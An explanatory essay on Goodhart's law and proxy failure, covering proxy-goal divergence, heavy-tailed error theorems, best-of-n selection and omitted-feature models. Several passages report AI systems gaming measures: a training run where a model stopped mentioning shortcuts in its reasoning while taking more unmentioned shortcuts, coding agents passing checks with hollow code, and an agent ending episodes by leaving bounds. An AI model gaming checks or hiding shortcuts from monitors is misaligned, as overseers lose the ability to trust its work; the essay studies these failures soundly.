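# When a measured proxy replaces the goal it stands for, and whether optimisation changes what people value

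## What a proxy is and three things that can go wrong

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about and cannot easily measure. Schools judge what pupils have learned by test scores, and governments judge the welfare of a population by gross domestic product. The goal is what the people in charge care about, whether or not anyone can measure it. People use proxies wherever they have to compare and choose. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) lists publication counts in science, patient numbers in medicine and votes in politics, each of which has a critical literature on the harm caused by pursuing it.

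Three different complaints are often called Goodhart's law. Some critics say that a proxy no longer gives much information about the goal. Others say that people inside an institution have forgotten the goal and now care about the number instead. A third worry is that a service that learns from its users' behaviour might raise its number by changing what they want. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

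### Goal, proxy and optimisation pressure

The owners of a hypothetical video service want viewers' time to be well spent, meaning that viewers who look back on an evening's watching are glad of it. The service doesn't record whether they are glad, but it does record how many minutes each viewer watches each day. The staff therefore use minutes watched to decide which videos to put on the front page and whether the next video should start automatically.

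*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a notation for this case. Let *s* be a possible state of the system, here one way of arranging the service. The goal is a function *G*, where *G(s)* is the amount of well-spent time that results from *s*. The proxy is a function *M*, where *M(s)* is the number of minutes. The staff cannot measure *G(s)*, so they set a threshold *c* and keep only the arrangements for which *M(s)* ≥ *c*.

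Optimisation pressure is how strongly a procedure of this sort favours high values of the proxy. In this simple setting, raising *c* raises the pressure. A manager who glances at the minutes once a quarter before choosing between two front pages applies very little pressure. Software that tries thousands of arrangements a day and keeps the top handful applies much more, even though the proxy and the goal are the same.

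Manheim and Garrabrant say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. We also use the term when the relationship seriously weakens. Some authors use "proxy failure" for all of these problems, but the phrase is more useful in a narrow sense, for cases where raising the proxy further lowers the goal. A Goodhart effect can occur while the goal is still rising. For example, time well spent may keep increasing, but by much less than we would expect from the minutes.

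### Why people use proxies at all

Despite the trouble with proxies, people use them partly because pursuing the goal directly is expensive. The video service could telephone a sample of viewers every week and ask about their evenings, but it would get few answers and get them late. Braganza stresses the lateness. Journal editors would like to know whether a finding will replicate before they accept the paper, but nobody knows yet. Limited resources constrain proxies too, since a test can hold only so many questions and a paper can have only so many reviewers. Ease of measurement also affects which proxy people pick. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, argues that the availability of data largely dictated the choice of the h-index, a score that the physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed for ranking scientists by their citations.

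Proxies also make options comparable. Braganza treats this as the fundamental reason for using them, because a decision requires someone to rank the options, and a ranking requires a single scale. Two front pages may be good in different ways, one restful and the other instructive, but both can be scored by the minutes readers spend on them. The need for such a scale grows with the size of the organisation. Dan Davies, a writer on management and finance, argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that once a system is too complex for one manager to keep track of, somebody has to produce numbers that trigger a closer look when they stray from the norm.

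Institutions also rely on formal indicators because they are easy to understand and to defend when someone demands an account, according to *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), which draws on older studies of the "audit society". An editor at the video service who drops a popular series because minutes fell can show a chart, while one who drops it because it seemed to leave people worse off has to defend a judgement. Manheim's list of what makes a metric workable includes low cost, availability, simplicity, fairness, trust and resistance to corruption, and a measure could do well on most of these while following the goal only loosely.

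Using a proxy can still make sense despite these problems. In an interview for the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Braganza called proxies unavoidable because nobody can look into students' heads. He added that optimisation pressure does not necessarily make a measure useless.

### Three failures at the video service

Suppose minutes watched are a decent guide at first, because the viewers who watch longest are mostly those who find the most videos they are glad to have seen. The staff then make each video start automatically after the last. Minutes jump, and much of the increase comes from viewers who have fallen asleep or left the room. The number has become a worse guide, which is a Goodhart effect, but nobody's wants have changed. The staff still care about time well spent and are dismayed when they find out, and the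 viewers like what they always liked.

Suppose instead that there is no automatic play and minutes still track time well spent as closely as ever. After some years of weekly charts, the staff celebrate a rise in minutes and no longer ask what it was supposed to indicate. If someone showed them a change that would raise minutes and waste people's evenings, they would make it. Nobody does, so the viewers notice nothing. Management researchers call this surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the thing it was meant to represent. Manheim describes managers who forget that their measures are imperfect proxies. Philosophers describe a related problem called value capture, in which a simplified value from outside comes to dominate a person's reasoning.

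Both differ from working for a bonus. An employee whose bonus depends on minutes may pursue them while thinking they are a silly target, and will stop when the bonus stops.

Another problem can arise even when a service's staff care about time well spent and survey viewers to check the minutes against it. Suppose their recommendation software, which is optimised only to increase minutes watched, shows people more and more long serials with cliffhangers. Viewers who used to watch one documentary and go to bed gradually come to prefer six episodes at a sitting. They sincerely report that the evening was well spent, so minutes and reported satisfaction rise together. This is a preference shift, a change in what someone prefers that is caused by the system serving them. An objective that rewards such changes contains an influence incentive. The survey does not detect the shift because viewers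 answer it according to their changed tastes.

Whether anything has gone wrong for these viewers depends on whether we judge by what they want now or by what they wanted last year. The service is meeting its goal by their present wants but not by their earlier ones, and if the earlier ones count, minutes watched have stopped tracking the goal. So a preference shift can happen without a Goodhart effect only if "well spent" means well spent according to what viewers want when they are asked. Not every shift is harmful, since people also acquire good tastes from what others put in front of them.

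Formal models give some support to the idea that a proxy can fail without any change in what people want. Braganza describes one by Smaldino and McElreath in which research methods pass from one generation of scientists to the next according to how many publications they yield. Nobody in the model tries to publish more or changes methods in response to incentives. But less rigorous methods yield more papers, and the scientists who use them train more successors, so under most plausible conditions those methods take over and the publication count ends up rewarding bad work.

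Braganza's simulation adds agents who care about the shared goal. Their motivation limits the drift towards the proxy, but competition can still undermine their ability to pursue that goal, a condition he calls lock-in. These models show only that this could happen. In a real company the problems would probably occur together, if only because staff who care only about minutes will not run the survey that would reveal the sleeping viewers.

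### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when he made the remark now known as Goodhart's law. In the early 1970s, central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart acknowledges that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973-74 might have weakened them anyway. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

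He therefore proposed "Goodhart's Law" at a conference in Sydney in 1975, which holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He has since described this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports some later support from a study by Andersen of several developed economies. In each country, the measure of money that policy targeted had a different relationship to the economy from the measures it did not target.

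Goodhart's remark is about inference. A central bank could still count money accurately, but it lost the relationship between money and incomes on which its policy relied. His later work addresses the same problem. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model people who manipulate, at a known cost, the data that go into a prediction formula. The formula goes wrong because it was fitted to unmanipulated data. Their remedy is to judge each candidate formula by how it performs under the manipulation it would provoke. Goodhart was therefore right to include the words "tend to" in the 1975 version.

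Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how to evaluate public programmes, formulated his law at about the same time, and Manheim thinks Campbell was first. Campbell wrote that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure on them to falsify it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track.

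One of Campbell's examples was a police department judged by the share of crimes it solves. Officers could distort the figure by leaving complaints unrecorded. They could also reward a burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of old unsolved burglaries, some of which he had perhaps not committed, and this harmed justice as well as the figure. Goodhart's remark has no counterpart to this second half of Campbell's law. According to Manheim, Campbell saw participants exploiting metrics, while Goodhart saw an inference about a system break down when the rules changed.

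The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart or Campbell, wrote the sentence that nearly everyone quotes, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article about audit in British universities, and closely resembles an earlier wording by Keith Hoskin, whose 1996 essay she cites. Strathern's sentence is about measures in general, whereas Goodhart's was about statistical regularities, and it omits Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more".

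Davies objects that the law cannot be right in this form. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and its thermometer keeps working. Davies also points out in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* that Goodhart was an adviser on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have been against targets as such. On this reading, the law applies to intermediate quantities, which people target because they believe them to be related to something else. It does not apply to a health service that counts smallpox cases because it wants fewer of them.

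Davies is right about the aphorism, but his correction applies to fewer measures than it seems to. One reader replied that officials count only the cases that someone detects or reports, so they could lower the count by testing less. The advice to target the thing itself doesn't help the video service, because nobody can directly measure time well spent.

Strathern's sentence, Goodhart's remark and Campbell's law can all be true even if nobody's wants change. The four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish behind Goodhart effects don't require such a change either. One of them involves people who game a metric for their own ends, which they can do without any change in what they want. So of the problems at the video service, only the sleeping viewers illustrate Goodhart's law. The cases of the staff who love minutes and the viewers with new tastes depend on claims about what agents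 want, which no correlation between minutes and time well spent can settle.

### Attitudes, preferences and values

The phrase "what agents want" is too loose for weighing evidence because it can refer to attitudes, preferences or values. An attitude is an opinion on a particular matter, as when a viewer thinks the new crime serial is dull. A preference is a ranking of options, such as wanting to watch a documentary tonight more than the serial. A value is a general standard by which she ranks options, for instance that an evening should leave her rested or better informed.

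Attitudes and preferences can change while standards stay the same. A friend persuades her that the serial is a careful piece of work about the courts, and she now ranks it above the documentary. Her attitude and her preference have changed, but her standard has not, since she has only learned that the serial meets it. Her standard would change if she stopped caring whether her evenings left her rested or informed, and asked only whether they had been exciting.

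Researchers also measure attitudes, preferences and values in different ways. A questionnaire can measure an attitude in a minute. Choices are evidence about preferences, but they also depend on which options people are shown. If the service takes documentaries off its front page, the viewer will probably watch more serials even though her ranking of the two hasn't changed. Researchers can infer a value only from many choices, made in different settings over a long time. An experiment that shifts opinions on one topic for an afternoon is therefore weak evidence that it changed anyone's values, even if the shift is large.

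## Four ways a measure fails when it is optimised

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can weaken the link between a proxy and its goal. A single measure can fail in all four ways at once, and fixing one may not fix the others. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in it. In the extremal variant, selection leads to unusual cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, people act on a system to raise the proxy and thereby change whatever connected it to the goal. In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims exploits the proxy.

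### Regressional: part of a high score is luck

Suppose the staff of the video service must pick one of 1,000 front-page arrangements, where *G* is again time well spent and *M* is minutes watched. Manheim and Garrabrant model this variant as *M = G + noise*, where the noise is normally distributed. Let *G* and the noise be independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An arrangement with score *M* then has an expected *G* of *M*/2, because *G* and the noise contribute equally on average.

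The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.2. *M* has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the highest *M* among the arrangements averages about 4.6. Half of this is noise, so the winning arrangement has a *G* of only about 2.3. If the staff could measure *G* itself, they would find an arrangement with a *G* of about 3.2.

| Number of options | Highest *M* | *G* of the option with the highest *M* | Highest *G* available |
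|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

*G* keeps rising as the number of options grows. In every row the staff get about 71% of what perfect measurement would have given them, matching the 0.71 correlation between *M* and *G*. The regressional variant alone therefore wastes effort but does no harm. Staff who assume *G* equals the score will expect 4.6 and be disappointed, but they have still made the best choice they could given their information.

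Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error. Better measurement reduces the problem. If the staff ranked arrangements by the average of their current measure and a second one with independent noise of the same size, the winner's expected *G* would rise from 2.3 to about 2.6. They could also halve the winning score to correct their estimate of the winner's *G*.

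The correlation between *M* and *G* weakens under selection. Among the top thousandth of arrangements by *M*, it is about 0.25. These arrangements have such similar scores that the remaining differences in *M* are little help in predicting *G*.

### When the error has heavy tails

The calculation above relies on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare, but they can be more common in real measures. A viewer who goes on holiday for two weeks and leaves a serial playing may add more minutes than a hundred other viewers add in an evening. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential. Power laws are the standard example.

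If the staff keep only options that score at least *m*, an option with *G* = 1 needs an error of at least *m* − 1 to pass, and an option with *G* = 0 needs an error of at least *m*. The table shows how many times more likely the better option is to pass under three error distributions with different tails. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the power-law error exceeds *x* with probability *x*^−2.5 for any *x* above 1.

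| Threshold *m* | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

If a measure's error is normally distributed, the stricter the threshold, the better it separates good options from poor ones. If the error is exponential, the strictness of the threshold makes no difference to how well it separates them. If the error follows a power law, good and poor options become almost equally likely to pass as the threshold rises, so a very strict threshold chooses between them almost at random.

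El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove how this affects the goal. Most of their results assume that *G* and the error are independent, and they model optimisation as keeping only the top fraction of options by *M*. Suppose *G* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential error, the average *G* of the selected options rises and then levels off as selection gets stricter. They call this a weak Goodhart effect, because further selection is useless. With power-law error, average *G* rises, then drops sharply, and ends at one half, the same as random choice. They call this a strong Goodhart effect, because past a certain point stricter selection does harm.

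In the strong case, *M* and *G* become negatively correlated among the top options. If the errors follow a power law, options that need a larger error to pass the threshold tend to overshoot it by more. Poor options need larger errors, so they tend to get the very highest scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough guide from this setting. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, the strictest safe selection is about the top half. With 0.99 it is about the top 14%, and safely taking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures don't generalise. If the goal follows a power law too, and the error has the thinner tail, the measure becomes nearly perfect under strong selection. Even when the error has the thicker tail, problems can hold off until selection is much stronger. In one of their examples, they started only when selection kept about one option in four million.

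*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a related result for many more distributions, again assuming that goal and error are independent. As the threshold rises, the average goal among the selected options returns to its level without selection, provided that the goal has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, and that the error is "subexponential". This means roughly that when two such errors have a very large sum, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal grows without limit.

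If a measure's error is independent of the goal, choosing among options that score above a threshold never gives a lower average goal value than choosing at random, because a better option is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Threshold selection can do worse than random choice only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail for worse options. Only terrible options can then get extreme scores, so the average goal value falls without limit as the threshold rises.

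In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study two settings in which the error depends on the goal. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. The correlation between measure and goal among top options still shrinks to zero, but the goal keeps growing, so they call this case benign. In the second, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when the goal is small, and selection drives the goal down to its minimum. They call the effect strong when the goal falls to its minimum, and weak whenever the goal stays below its maximum. The case in which average *G* returns to one half is therefore strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one.

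Dependence can spoil the result for normal errors as well. Kwa and colleagues imagine a standard normal goal and a proxy that is exact for unusual options, but has normal error with a variance of 4 for options whose goal lies between −1 and 1. Nearly everything that scores very highly is then one of these middling options, so the expected goal cannot keep growing. (They put its limit at 0. It should be 1, because even among middling options a high threshold favours the better ones.)

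A similar problem arises when software picks the highest-scoring of several chatbot answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed, with right answers scoring higher on average but wrong ones varying more. Under these assumptions, increasing the number of answers, *n*, at first makes the chosen answer more likely to be right, then less likely. The turning point is near *n* = exp(*d*²/(2*s*²)), where *d* is the difference between the averages and *s* the difference between the standard deviations. If *d* is 1, the turning point is about 3,000 answers when *s* is 0.25 and about seven when *s* is 0.5.

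Simulations in *Whether or Where?* (2026) are consistent with this. With independent normal errors, picking the highest-scoring of up to 512 options never lowered quality. Quality eventually fell when the errors were strongly heavy-tailed, at all six levels of correlation between score and quality. One distribution with only slightly heavy tails caused no fall within that range, so a heavy tail may not matter at the amount of selection used in practice. When the size of the error varied from option to option, picking the highest-scoring option could be worse than choosing at random.

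It is harder to tell which of these cases describes a real proxy, because nobody can observe the error without measuring the goal. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training by predicting what people would prefer. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, including those for 16,000 texts that a chatbot had written, which suggests but does not establish that the errors are light-tailed too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that strong optimisation against reward models lowers true performance. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on the goal.

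El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that heavy-tailed errors may arise when an algorithm changes the environment in which people later judge it. In their toy simulation, a recommender's measure underestimates how much past recommendations influence a user. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms, but the algorithm that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate. They do not consider this compelling evidence about real recommenders.

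In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that strong Goodhart effects are a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They assume that training resembles selecting for a high proxy score, that nobody can write the developer's goal as a formula, and that the error can grow in the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained. From this they infer that the error probably does not have a thinner tail than the goal. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers should limit optimisation on principle.

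This argument relies on existing theorems and proves no new one. Not knowing whether an error has a heavy tail is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that it does. A heavy tail alone would also not be enough for the worst outcomes, which require the error to depend on the goal or the proxy to omit part of the goal. The point about the breaking point is stronger, although it matters less where people can check the goal at some expense. The video service could telephone a sample of viewers after each change and stop when their answers got worse. Maier and colleagues worry that with a sufficiently capable AI system, the damage might already be irreversible when such a check detects it.

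### Extremal: beyond the range where the proxy worked

A proxy can also fail without any random error. People usually learn how a proxy relates to a goal from ordinary cases, but optimisation leads to extreme ones, where that relationship may not hold. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

A measure can fail because the learned relationship between it and the goal was too simple. Suppose the staff have only seen evenings of up to three hours, where a straight line closely fits the relationship between minutes and time well spent. The true relationship contains another term that is negligible at two hours but large at eight. The staff discover it only after they have selected for eight-hour evenings.

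The other is a change of regime. The relationship the staff found is right for the range they observed, but a different one holds outside it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, *G = M + x* up to some value of *M* and *G = M + y* above it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. In those winds, a given reading corresponds to more damage than readings from calmer days would suggest.

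Limits on what is possible can have the same effect. Minutes (*M*) and time well spent (*G*) might be positively correlated, but with every feasible arrangement lying inside a circle centred on zero on a chart of *M* against *G*. The arrangement with the highest *M* out of a few dozen will then probably do well on both. The one with the highest *M* out of many millions will lie close to the point on the circle where *M* is largest, and *G* is zero at that point. With enough optimisation, the correlation among ordinary arrangements no longer affects which arrangement is chosen.

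It helps here to gather new evidence about the goal as *M* moves outside its familiar range, or to keep *M* within that range, but not to measure *M* more precisely. To help stay within the range, the staff might choose at random from the top tenth of arrangements instead of always taking the top one.

Chatbot developers often take another approach, penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty is not enough when the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed. A model could behave exactly as before almost all of the time and, very rarely, produce an answer with an extremely high score. Its average score would rise sharply while the divergence stayed close to zero, and its users would be no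 better off. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist but do not show that training would find them, and they note that a bounded score rules them out.

The method of selection matters too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that picking the best of *n* answers avoids the severe form of this problem if the tails are lighter than a power law. The highest score then grows only as a power of the logarithm of *n*, so a few outliers cannot dominate so easily. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the shape of the proxy's tail to analyse when to select aggressively and when to select cautiously.

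### Causal: acting on the proxy

So far, the staff have only chosen among arrangements. Once people intervene to raise a number, they can change the relationship that made the number informative. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this can happen even when people understand the original relationship correctly and with certainty. A planner may know exactly how strong the wind is at every site and still build so many windmills that they slow the wind.

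They distinguish three kinds of intervention. The first kind acts on a cause that the measure and the goal share. For example, scores on two tests may be correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores on one test will predict scores on the other less well. The second kind holds constant a variable through which the goal used to influence the measure. The third kind sets the measure directly, as when a teacher alters the grades. Automatic play at the video service was close to the third kind, since it added viewing minutes without giving anyone a better evening.

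Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a recent case. In a small run, training pressure reached the model's written reasoning and reduced its mentions of shortcuts, which were the measure. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

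Unlike the regressional and extremal kinds, causal failure disappears if people only select cases by the measure and don't try to change it. Viewers who watch more unprompted might still be the ones who enjoy their evenings most, even when pushing everyone to watch more doesn't increase enjoyment. A small randomised trial can therefore reveal the problem, as long as the staff assess the goal in a way that the intervention doesn't affect. Google could detect the change in its model because it looked for signs of shortcuts in the solutions as well as in the reasoning.

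### Adversarial: when someone else uses the proxy

In the adversarial variant, a second party with its own goal exploits the proxy. Sometimes nobody has offered this party an incentive, and it only needs to know how the regulator will choose. Manheim and Garrabrant write the regulator's proxy as *M = G + X*, where *G* is the goal and *X* is whatever else raises the score. Suppose *X* at the video service is mostly cliffhangers, and a company puts its advertisements in the videos with the strongest ones. When the service selects for minutes watched, it also selects for cliffhangers, so it fills its front page with the company's advertisements without much pressure from the company.

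In other cases the regulator creates the motive by paying people to raise the proxy, and those people look for causes of the proxy that the regulator overlooked or assumed were fixed. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India which they say may be apocryphal. In the story, British officials offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The officials had assumed that nobody could control the supply of cobras.

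Paid agents can also cause the other kinds of failure. They may search through so many options that they find the ones whose scores are most inflated by error, or push the proxy into a range where nobody has checked it against the goal. A second measure with independent error helps a lot against ordinary noise, but it is little use against people who can game both measures.

Regulators can keep the formula secret, change it from time to time, inspect a random sample of cases or attach less money to the result. Secrecy tends to become less effective as people learn which cases succeed. Hennessy and Goodhart judge a formula by how it performs after people have responded to it. Their approach doesn't rely on secrecy, but it requires a good estimate of what manipulation costs.

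### Objections to the taxonomy

An online essay, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, criticises Garrabrant's earlier version of this scheme. Its main objection is that the regressional variant isn't an example of Goodhart's law. A basketball scout who goes only by height will miss the best player, who may be 6 feet 3 inches tall. But if average ability keeps rising with height, height was already an imperfect measure before the scout used it, and using it has not made it worse. The essay suggests reserving "Goodhart" for failures beyond this unavoidable error.

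Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed. The objection seems right about normal noise. In the front-page example, the expected goal is *M*/2 at every value of *M*, so the regularity the staff rely on never collapses. Only the correlation coefficient falls, and the essay dismisses that as a technicality of looking at a narrow range. But if the noise in *M = G + noise* follows a power law, the regularity does collapse, and this would count as Goodhart even on the essay's narrower definition.

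The essay also says that "adversarial" is much broader than the other categories, and suggests dividing it by how the incentive goes wrong. An incentive may reward the wrong outcome most, or it may reward the right outcome most but still mislead people or machines on the way there. In one example, an agent learning to navigate a room received so many penalties that it learned to walk out of bounds and end the episode quickly. The essay puts false reporting, such as executives inflating their company's earnings to get a bonus, in another group.

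In his reply, Manheim largely accepts this criticism. He says the joint paper was clear that the adversarial variant was less well understood than the others. He later wrote a separate paper on failures that involve several agents, where he concluded that all of these are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, "adversarial" indicates who caused a failure, and the regulator still has to find out whether it came from noise, extreme values or an intervention.

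This also bears on the complaint that the scheme defines the adversarial variant in terms of agents but the others mostly in terms of statistics, so its categories may overlap or leave gaps. Google's training run, for example, looks causal if the training pressure was an intervention on an indicator, but adversarial if the model counts as an agent with its own aims. The essay's author has mostly dropped this objection, reasoning that Goodhart effects are too varied for a single formalism.

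Later writers have also changed what the terms mean. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to AI agents that write software, defines a regressional failure as a correlation that degrades under optimisation pressure. This is close to Manheim and Garrabrant's general definition of a Goodhart effect, and it omits selection for noise. The paper's extremal category includes 2,243 records of agents that passed automatic checks with hollow code. Many of these could equally be causal failures, since the agents passed the checks without doing the work the checks were supposed to indicate.

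## When maximising a proxy makes things worse

Many proxies leave out part of the goal, unlike those in the last section, which mostly measured the whole goal with some error. A school's test scores, for example, may measure reading and arithmetic accurately but not measure curiosity at all. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this case using a model they first presented in 2020. In the model, maximising the proxy can leave people worse off than doing nothing, even though there is no noise or cheating and everything the proxy counts is good.

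### How omitted features fall to their minimum

In the model, a state of the world is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature that people care about. True utility represents the goal. It depends on all *n* features and increases with each of them. The proxy depends on only *k* of the features, where *k* is less than *n*, and increases with each of those. Every feature has a lowest possible value. Each state uses resources, with higher values of any feature using more, and only states that use no more than a fixed amount are feasible. An optimiser moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

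Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none of them can be negative, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, they end up with about 7.1 of each and no variety or well-being, for a total of 14.1. A service that began with 2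 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of variety and well-being would therefore fall from 16 to 14.1.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, listed the strictly increasing utility function among its unjustified assumptions. A more important assumption is that the optimiser can trade any feature for any other. Real recommendation software can't set variety or well-being directly. It chooses which items to show, and each choice affects many features at once. If everything it could do to raise revenue also kept the community content, it couldn't sacrifice the community's contentment for revenue. The theorem is therefore a better guide to optimisers with many options than to those with few.

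Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof needs the proxy to increase with the features it counts, but doesn't need true utility to do so. The result therefore also covers a proxy that only correlates with the goal without being part of it, as minutes watched correlate with time well spent. He suggests that this helps explain why such correlations disappear under optimisation.

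### A worked example

In Neth's own example, people care about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and true utility is *x* + *y*. Neither feature can fall below 0, and 2^*x* + 2^*y* can be at most 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses up twice as much of that limit as the one before. True utility is highest when the two features share the limit equally. Then 2^*x* and 2^*y* are both 10, each feature is about 3.32, and the total is about 6.64.

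Suppose beauty is too hard to measure, so someone maximises *x* alone. They end with *y* = 0 and 2^*x* = 19, so *x* is about 4.25 and the total is also about 4.25. This is a loss if the world began at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a small gain if it began at (2, 2), with a total of 4.

The model doesn't specify a route. The table shows one possible route from (3, 3), where the optimiser uses up the spare budget before taking anything from *y*.

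| *x* (the proxy) | *y* | *x* + *y* (true utility) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The total first rises with the proxy, then falls back to its starting value by the time *x* reaches 4. The whole net loss comes from the last quarter-point increase in *x*. A world that begins at (2, 2) can use its spare budget to reach (4, 2), with a total of 6, and then follow the same last rows down to a total of 4.25. Proxy failure, where raising the proxy further lowers the goal, therefore happens on both routes, but only the world that began at (3, 3) ends up worse off than it started.

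### Compactness, and why Neth rejects it

Letting an omitted feature fall to its minimum isn't always a mistake. Suppose the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. A unit of either feature uses up the same amount of the limit, but a unit of *y* adds twice as much utility, so people should put everything into *y*, which is what maximising the proxy does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore need a further condition to show that optimisation does harm, and they use compactness.

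Compactness requires that, if we ignore the features' lower limits, the states that reach any given level of utility within the budget form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if we go far enough in any direction, we reach states that either cost too much or fall below that level. Diminishing returns and rising costs both make this more likely.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness is necessary and sufficient for a strong kind of harm. If it holds and an omitted feature can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually reduces utility to any chosen level or below, however low that level is. The feasible states at least as good as the chosen level then form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. The optimiser can beat that score by lowering an omitted feature and using the freed resources to raise a counted one. The highest proxy scores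 therefore belong to states worse than the chosen level.

The happiness and beauty example satisfies compactness, which guarantees a worse outcome only if the lower limits are low enough. If *y* could fall to −10, maximising *x* would bring the total down to about −5.7. But *y* stops at 0 in the example, and the world that began at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off. Neth therefore argues that the condition is too weak to explain ordinary proxy failure.

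He also argues that the compactness condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower bound. Suppose utility is 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks states exactly as *x* + *y* does. Maximising *x* still takes the world from (3, 3) to a state that people like less. But compactness fails, because every feasible state has a utility above 0, however low its features, and the set of feasible states is unbounded.

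This second objection seems right if the question is whether people end up worse off, which depends only on how they rank the states. It has less force against what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to prove, that the harm could be arbitrarily large, because a floor on utility rules that out.

### Minimal Balance, Actual Balance and the size of the loss

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to any of those states. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had left things alone.

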